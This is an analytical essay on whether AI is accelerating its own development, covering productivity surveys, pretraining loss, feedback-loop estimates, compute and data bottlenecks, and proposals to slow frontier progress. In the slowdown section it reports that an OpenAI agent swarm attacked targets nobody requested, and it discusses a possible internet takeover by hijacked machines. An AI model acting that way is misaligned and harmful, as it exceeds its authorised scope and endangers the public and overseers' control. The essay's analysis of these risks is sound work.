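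Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one straightforward reading of the March figure, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or trade it for employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes a gain this large as very unlikely. Employees may instead be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, where it saves the most time, or counting work they would never have done by hand.

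METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026) produced lower numbers. Respondents estimated that they worked 3 times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

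Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's 2025 trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, developers were reluctant to include tasks that they might have to do without AI (METR, 2026). A trial that leaves out the tasks AI helps with most will tend to underestimate the benefit.

The surveys therefore probably overstate the gain, while recent trials may understate it. Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not measure the pace of research. In METR's results, people who report being 12 times as productive work at a company whose models are improving about twice as fast. Some of that gap is probably exaggeration, and the rest may arise because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, however quickly they can write the code.

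### OpenAI's pretraining record

The best new data from another company are about *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

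OpenAI disclosed its models' loss on its internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Newer models have fallen below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest that the decline should slow.

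The sevenfold figure is large partly because measured progress had been so slow before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which the measure leaves out. The ratio can therefore be large even if overall capability has accelerated much less.

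Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. One possible source is the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, which OpenAI changed after GPT-4. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer pieces, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change could have hidden progress after GPT-4 and made the later acceleration look sharper. It could not explain a fall in loss between recent models that use the same tokenizer.

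OpenAI also tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text. Its own code might be unusually easy for its own models to predict, but this is less likely to explain the whole fall because Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The acceleration in pretraining is probably real, but it is much weaker evidence of feedback. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR found a larger role for AI at Anthropic, but that finding concerns the company's overall progress rather than pretraining alone, so the two are compatible.

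In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expects the agents to be worth the computing power they use, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September, Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate the strength of the loop. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

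$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra research effort per ECI point} \times \text{ECI points per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, is about 1.

The last quantity is how much a gain in efficiency increases capability. Data from many models suggest that multiplying computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5.

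Nobody has directly measured the middle quantity, which is how much one more ECI point raises research effort. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be above $1/6.5$, or about 15%. A 15% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 15% too, which is enough to add another ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

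To check whether AI meets this standard, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's March survey at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half of what the standard requires.

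The 9% figure is likely too high as an average, since the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. It could still be too low for the present. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the benefit of each extra point has been rising, and an average since early 2025 will understate the current benefit.

The conclusion also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining large models to tenfold a year for all of AI development. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration then falls to about 7% per point, so an increase of 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%.

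### Why is Naam's estimate so much lower?

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues but is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate 0.56.

Less generous assumptions about people's productivity are enough to produce a difference of this size. Cunningham and colleagues treat the fourfold gain as though it applied to all research effort, but research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't supply. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, making that work four times as productive multiplies the total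 by only about 1.6.

This table shows the strength of the loop for different gains in productivity over the 16 ECI points, keeping the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5:

| Gain in people's productivity | Strength if it applies to all research effort | Strength if people's work is a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |

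A gain of two to four times applied to a third of research effort gives almost exactly Naam's range, as does a gain of around 1.3 to 1.6 times applied to all of it.

Naam has other reasons to doubt large gains. He argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he extends the argument to large groups of agents, which he thinks add more speed than intelligence. Using OpenAI's data, he also finds that the length of real research tasks AI can do at the company grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict.

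The adjustment for experiments is reasonable, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves note that research output rises by less than people's productivity on their own tasks. But a fixed share of one third may overcorrect. AI agents can also choose better experiments and run each one with less computing power, and salaries may be a poor guide to the value of those improvements. The true strength could easily lie between 0.2 and 0.56.

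### Do the November findings change the verdict?

AI could double the pace of progress without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose coding agents let a company gain 28 ECI points a year instead of 14, but each later model helps its researchers no more than the last. The better tools would raise the pace once but would not keep raising it. Anthropic's staff and computing power were both growing, so METR could not directly observe whether the pace would keep rising without that growth.

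A loop below the threshold can still add a lot. At a strength of 0.56, a breakthrough worth 10 ECI points would improve research enough to add another 5.6 points, then about 3.2 more, and so on. AI would end up about 23 points ahead of where it would have been without the breakthrough. At a strength of 0.8, the total would be 50 points, and at 1 the additions would stop shrinking.

METR's results are compatible with a loop strength well below 1. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from computing power that kept growing at the old rate, its software progress must have nearly tripled for the total to double. If AI achieved this by tripling research effort over two years, which is 28 points at the recent ECI trend, effort grew about 4% per point and the loop strength is about 0.26. If AI only doubled research effort, and something else explains the rest, the strength is about 0.16.

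Both figures are probably too low. Research effort would have to rise more than the pace of progress, because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work and faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. So if METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, the loop is probably at or above the strong end of Naam's range.

The staff reports of a 12-fold gain suggest a stronger loop, but still don't put it above the threshold. To average 15% per ECI point since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would have had to come within about 16 points. Opus 4.8 was already about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Fable 5.2 scores at least 5 points higher than Opus 4.8. If the best internal model is as capable as Fable 5.2, the average is at most about 12% per point, even if every employee's estimate is correct and the gain applies to all research effort.

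The most recent change is better evidence of the current pace than the average is. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Taken at face value, that would meet the standard of 15% per ECI point if the newer model were no more than about 4.5 points better, which is about two months of progress for Anthropic at 28 points a year. If the two sets of reports were three months apart, the gain would be about 10% per point, slightly above the September estimate but still below the standard.

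The September verdict still holds, but with less confidence than before. METR's study makes it harder to dismiss the feedback as something enthusiastic engineers imagined, and OpenAI's record suggests that algorithms may now be improving faster than the threefold yearly rate used in the calibration. Faster improvement would lower the threshold, but only if research effort hasn't grown just as quickly. OpenAI increased the share of computing power it gives to coding agents 100-fold in six months, so research effort may well have grown that quickly.

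## What could stop the feedback loop?

AI that speeds up AI research may still run short of something it can't supply for itself. Computing power for experiments is the most widely discussed example, and the best attempt to measure how much it matters produced two opposite results. Training data, human judgement, chips and money are other possible *bottlenecks*, meaning inputs that limit progress when they are scarce, however abundant the others become. Companies and governments could also slow the work on purpose.

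### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

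How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Bakers and ovens are complements, because a bakery with one oven gains very little from its hundredth baker.

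The standard formula for research effort $F$, with computing power $K$, labour $L$ and equal weight on each, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort rises to these levels:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times |
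|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort. At 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting level, so complementary inputs don't always halt research early.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation to find when software alone could produce explosive growth. If the elasticity is above 1, the old condition still applies, and the return to research must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If it is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, and in that case human researchers could have produced it on their own. Whitfill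 and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Even in the middle case, the feedback loop is hard to sustain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. If labour makes up a third of research effort, those returns fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, going back to 2014. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power and labor easy substitutes.

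But the largest models were growing too, and an experiment close to their size needs more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't remove this limit in this version of the model. They reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so the company can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

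Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and is far from the 90% estimate for the same company and year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, both results could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

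It's also unclear how close in size to a frontier model an experimental model has to be. Researchers who can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. If that ratio stays constant, Whitfill and Wu's conditions don't change, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs would loosen the limit.

Ho and Whitfill have therefore called for experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and compare how much they discover, or check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents in place of people to save money. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or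 both.

Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal the elasticity. In the formula above, it raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and luck could easily hide the difference. Ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 1.8 and 4.3, respectively. A company could test this by running ten times as many AI agents, though none will hire ten times as many people for a test.

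### Bigger training runs and better data

Final training runs need computing power too, and some algorithms may pay off only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme case in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training computing power $T$ as follows:

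$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

When $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept building larger ones and had no reason to look for other methods. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

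Whether a lack of data would stop the feedback loop depends partly on what algorithmic progress consists of. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of it is progress in data, such as better filtering of pretraining text and heavy spending on examples for later training. If so, an agent that can rewrite code but can't get better data will soon run out of improvements. Filtering in particular looks like a one-time gain, because a company can only remove the bad text once. Other researchers argue that most new methods let a model learn more from each piece of data, which has much the same effect as giving it more data.

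A lasting shortage of practice material seems unlikely for tasks with checkable answers, since AI can write programming problems along with the tests that score the answers. Good practice material for research judgement is harder to make. Models did badly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations, which, like training exercises, need a worthwhile task and a sound way to score it.

### Human judgement about research

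If AI lacks what researchers call "taste", the ability to choose promising problems and recognize which odd results are worth investigating, people will have to keep doing that part, and their speed will limit how fast research can go. Suppose a tenth of research work needs people and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would then go about 9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would only make it 10 times as fast.

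The limit would rise if the human share shrank, to 20 times at 5% and 100 times at 1%. Gains in capability raise the limit this way in Tadepalli's model, and fast enough automation also overcame the bottlenecks in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. This support is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed the last few per cent of a research job being automated.

Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, and another, of autonomous research attempts, that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. High ratings are also easier to get than good results, since many ideas that impress reviewers fail when someone tries them. On optimisation problems, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging.

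The need for human help already limits the feedback loop. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without human help. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Too many agents

A company could try to make up for weak judgement by running a million agents and keeping whatever works. But agents duplicate one another's work, pass on errors and produce results that somebody has to read. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses "lossy self-improvement" to describe a loop that loses part of each gain to frictions like these.

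A hypothetical example shows how such frictions can grow. Suppose each agent spends 0.1% of its time keeping up with every other agent. Then 100 agents do the work of about 90, and 500 do the work of about 250. Beyond 500, adding agents reduces total output. With 900, each agent spends about 90% of its time keeping up with the others, so together they do the work of only about 90.

Human teams avoid the worst of this friction by splitting into groups that report upwards, and agents could do the same. A company could also stop at 500 agents. So the friction limits what a company gains from more agents, but not from better ones.

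METR's NanoGPT test provides some evidence of falling returns. Human contributors paid roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but soon ran out of them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the low ones go quickly and a longer search with the same reach finds little. The comparison assumes that the agents' ability stays fixed, and models newer than the ones METR tested may be able to find further improvements.

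### Growth spurts

Making a model involves several algorithms, and AI may improve some of them far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that this will produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In their example, training needs two processes and the computing costs of the two add up. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms, overall efficiency $A$ is given by

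$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both start at 2, so overall efficiency is 1, and AI can improve only the second:

| Improvement in the second algorithm | $A_2$ | Overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| No limit | ∞ | 2.00 | 0 |

Each process initially accounts for half of the company's costs. AI can make one process almost free, but the company still has to pay for the other. If human researchers later double $A_1$ to 4, with $A_2$ at 200, overall efficiency rises to 3.92. Progress could therefore come in bursts, one each time somebody removes the current bottleneck.

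A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. For example, if a kernel, a small program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip, already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no researcher, human or artificial, can make it more than twice as efficient. Some other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. A new architecture, the basic design of a model, is much harder to check because someone has to train a model that uses it. In an Anthropic test, Claude made training code about 52 times faster, which is the kind of result that is easy to check. But making one step 52 times faster can speed up the whole process less than twofold.

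The start of a spurt would look much like the start of self-sustaining acceleration to people inside a company. In the example, the first doubling of $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by a third, but they couldn't tell from that figure that only a further 50% remains. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic could be the start of either. Knowing which algorithms AI is improving would help to tell them apart.

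### Chips, power and money

The limits discussed so far come from inside the research process, but a company also depends on outside supplies such as chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI computing capacity, and of 4- to 5-fold a year in the computing power used for the largest training runs since 2010. The largest runs can't outgrow the chip supply indefinitely, because they would take up an ever larger share of the world's capacity.

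Funding has a similar limit, which one of the co-authors, Basil Halperin, calls running out of GDP. A budget of $100 billion that triples every year would exceed world output in the seventh year. For spending to keep growing at that rate, AI would have to raise economic output a great deal before then. The limit could arrive much sooner if investors lose patience, since AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment. Investors were still patient in November, when Anthropic's stock market debut included an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. KSL had reported that the debut could be the largest ever.

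Data centres also need electricity and local acceptance. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That $85 billion is only slightly more than the value of a single Anthropic share offering.

A chip shortage would slow AI progress without necessarily stopping the loop. Suppose, as before, that growth in computing power used to provide half of Anthropic's progress, and that it still contributes the same amount now that the overall pace has doubled. It then accounts for a quarter of the total. If that growth stopped, the pace would immediately fall to 1.5 times the old one, and it would stay there as long as researchers could keep improving the software with the chips they had. If experiments are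 the bottleneck, they couldn't, and the software gains would fade too.

### What METR's finding covers

METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes.

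METR's finding should still be stronger evidence about the coming year than a regression on 27 observations, because METR's staff saw Anthropic's records and interviewed the people who would be waiting for chips. But Anthropic was adding computing power and staff throughout the study. METR concluded that progress can continue under those conditions, whereas Whitfill and Wu asked whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. The need to run experiments could prevent that acceleration without slowing Anthropic in 2027, provided new chips keep arriving.

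### Slowing down on purpose

People could also slow the loop deliberately. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

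Amodei doesn't propose a halt. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
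- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says that in 2023 he saw little value in a slowdown because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks there is plenty to study.

Rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman said OpenAI would take in outside evaluators too. But competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* China is another difficulty. The Indian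 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on advanced chips.

The effect of a slowdown would also depend on whether companies slowed their research or only their public releases. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it would barely affect the feedback loop, which depends on the models a company uses internally. It could even strengthen the loop by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers.

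In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining possible legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

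A speed limit could require a minimum period of testing before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Three months of testing per model would allow at most four generations a year, however good each model was at research. By Toby Ord's argument about generation time, this would also rule out a vertical asymptote. The rule would have to cover internal use, and evaluators would need to see the training runs to enforce it.

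So far the call to slow down has had no visible effect on the pace. METR still found the doubled pace in its study of Anthropic, which ran until October 29, almost seven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Seven weeks is a short time to detect a change, though, and Anthropic had started some of the training runs before he published the essay.

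## Would faster AI research produce superintelligence in every field?

AI could keep speeding up its own development without improving much at anything else. This feedback loop requires AI to get better at AI research, which includes writing fast code and finding more efficient training methods. A superintelligence would also have to far exceed the best people at law, management, medicine and nearly all other intellectual work. AI's most striking advances in 2026 have come in fields where a computer can check the answer. It is hard to say whether other fields will follow, partly because nobody has a good way to measure progress in them.

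### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into two kinds. *Narrow* capabilities, $C_1$, help to improve algorithms, while *broad* capabilities, $C_2$, raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, therefore keeps accelerating by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

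Each $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second. The first term is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further improvements, and the second is the indirect effect through AI's own research ability. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so an AI that couldn't negotiate a simple contract could still satisfy it.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep carrying over to them. Suppose that 1% more efficient algorithms at first make AI 1% more useful across the economy, but later only 0.5% more useful. Algorithms would then have to improve twice as fast just to keep broad capabilities growing at their old rate. The condition for broad acceleration adds a term for how the carry-over changes, called a *superelasticity*:

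$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The new term is zero if the carry-over stays constant and negative if it weakens. For example, suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by about 15% but weakens the carry-over by about 19%. Compared with the start, after ten doublings algorithms improve four times as fast, while broad capabilities improve half as fast. If a 1% gain in efficiency initially raised broad capabilities by 1%, and the carry-over kept weakening at this rate, broad capabilities could never exceed about 28 times their starting level, however efficient the algorithms became.

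Cunningham and colleagues suggest one reason why progress in AI research might carry over less to other fields. Larger training runs might be enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which good training data are scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they call their clean division between the two a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics, games and much of programming, so it would still affect the economy.

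Their best guess is that superelasticity is near zero for capability as the ECI measures it, because scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of computing power. This is only weak evidence for a broad acceleration, because the index consists mostly of tests with clear answers and could keep rising even if gains carried over less to messier work.

### Does AI do best where answers are easy to check?

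Training by trial and reward needs a score for every attempt. A computer can verify a formal proof, run a program against tests or confirm that an attack on a cipher recovers the key, so a company can score millions of attempts at these tasks cheaply, but it can't score five-year business plans this way.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit this explanation. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a better base model, solutions to questions its staff had long thought about began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. Software shows a similar pattern. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and used $251 worth of tokens to build a software package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

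Progress looks slower where someone has to judge what is worth doing. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff also thought AI was worse than they were at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of data and scientific writing. Researchers may overrate their own contributions, but other evidence is consistent with their account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

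*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "jagged" to describe AI that performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. How easily people can check AI's work explains only part of this unevenness. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. People can test such code, so AI ought to do it well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, both higher than the 43% for building research infrastructure.

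Some of these differences probably reflect difficulty, since a status update is easier to write than a change to a system that serves millions of people. Lenient grading may also explain some of them. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. If it did so again in November, the classifier may have accepted a plausible summary more readily than a program that crashed.

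### Do time horizons describe real work?

If benchmarks favour tidy tasks, they will exaggerate what AI can do elsewhere. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark trends with records of agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. For OpenAI, extrapolating from the ECI gives an 80% horizon of roughly 9 hours, which is 33 times his estimate of 16 minutes. For Google, it gives roughly 6 hours, which is 41 times his estimate of 9 minutes.

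Part of this gap may come from differences in whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google based their estimates on experienced staff, the unexplained gap could shrink to about three- or fourfold. The full gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months on both benchmarks and real work, real work would trail by less than two years.

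Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support this at high reliability but much less at 50%. The last two rows of this table come from a rough calculation that fits a logistic curve to the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
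| Approximate 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Approximate 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If both horizons had doubled every four months, they would have grown about 3.4-fold over this period. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two success rates provide very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, the figures suggest that agents have become much more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

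Low reliability matters less when answers are easy to check. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, and automatic tests can identify it. But someone who asks for four legal opinions has to work out which one is right. So an AI that succeeds half the time may be good enough to improve algorithms but of little use in much of the economy.

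Gary Marcus similarly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate used in METR's chart shows nothing about reliable performance. A 16-hour time horizon in software also doesn't mean that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

METR's own work supports some of this criticism. It scored many of its original tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that they also did substantially worse when their results were scored as a whole instead of automatically.

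Second Thoughts reports that agents' results followed fairly similar trends on tidier and messier tasks. That is some evidence against a widening gap between the two, but METR had no really messy tasks to test. Second Thoughts also notes that improvement can be slower in some kinds of work than in others, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than transistors.

Harder tests will only partly solve the problem. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It is also harder to agree on whether longer, more open-ended projects were done well, even when a human did them.

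### What does "twice as fast" mean on a capability scale?

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been gaining index points about twice as fast as before doesn't mean that they gained ability twice as fast, because no scale of AI ability has a natural unit. The table below expresses a year of progress in four ways, starting from an ECI score of 150. It compares the recent trend of 14 points with a pace twice as fast:

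| Measure | 14 points in a year | 28 points in a year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 14 more | 28 more |
| Percentage increase in the ECI score | 9% | 19% |
| 80% time horizon, if it doubles every 5 points | 7 times as long | 49 times as long |
| Exponential of the ECI | about 1.2 million times | about 1.4 trillion times |

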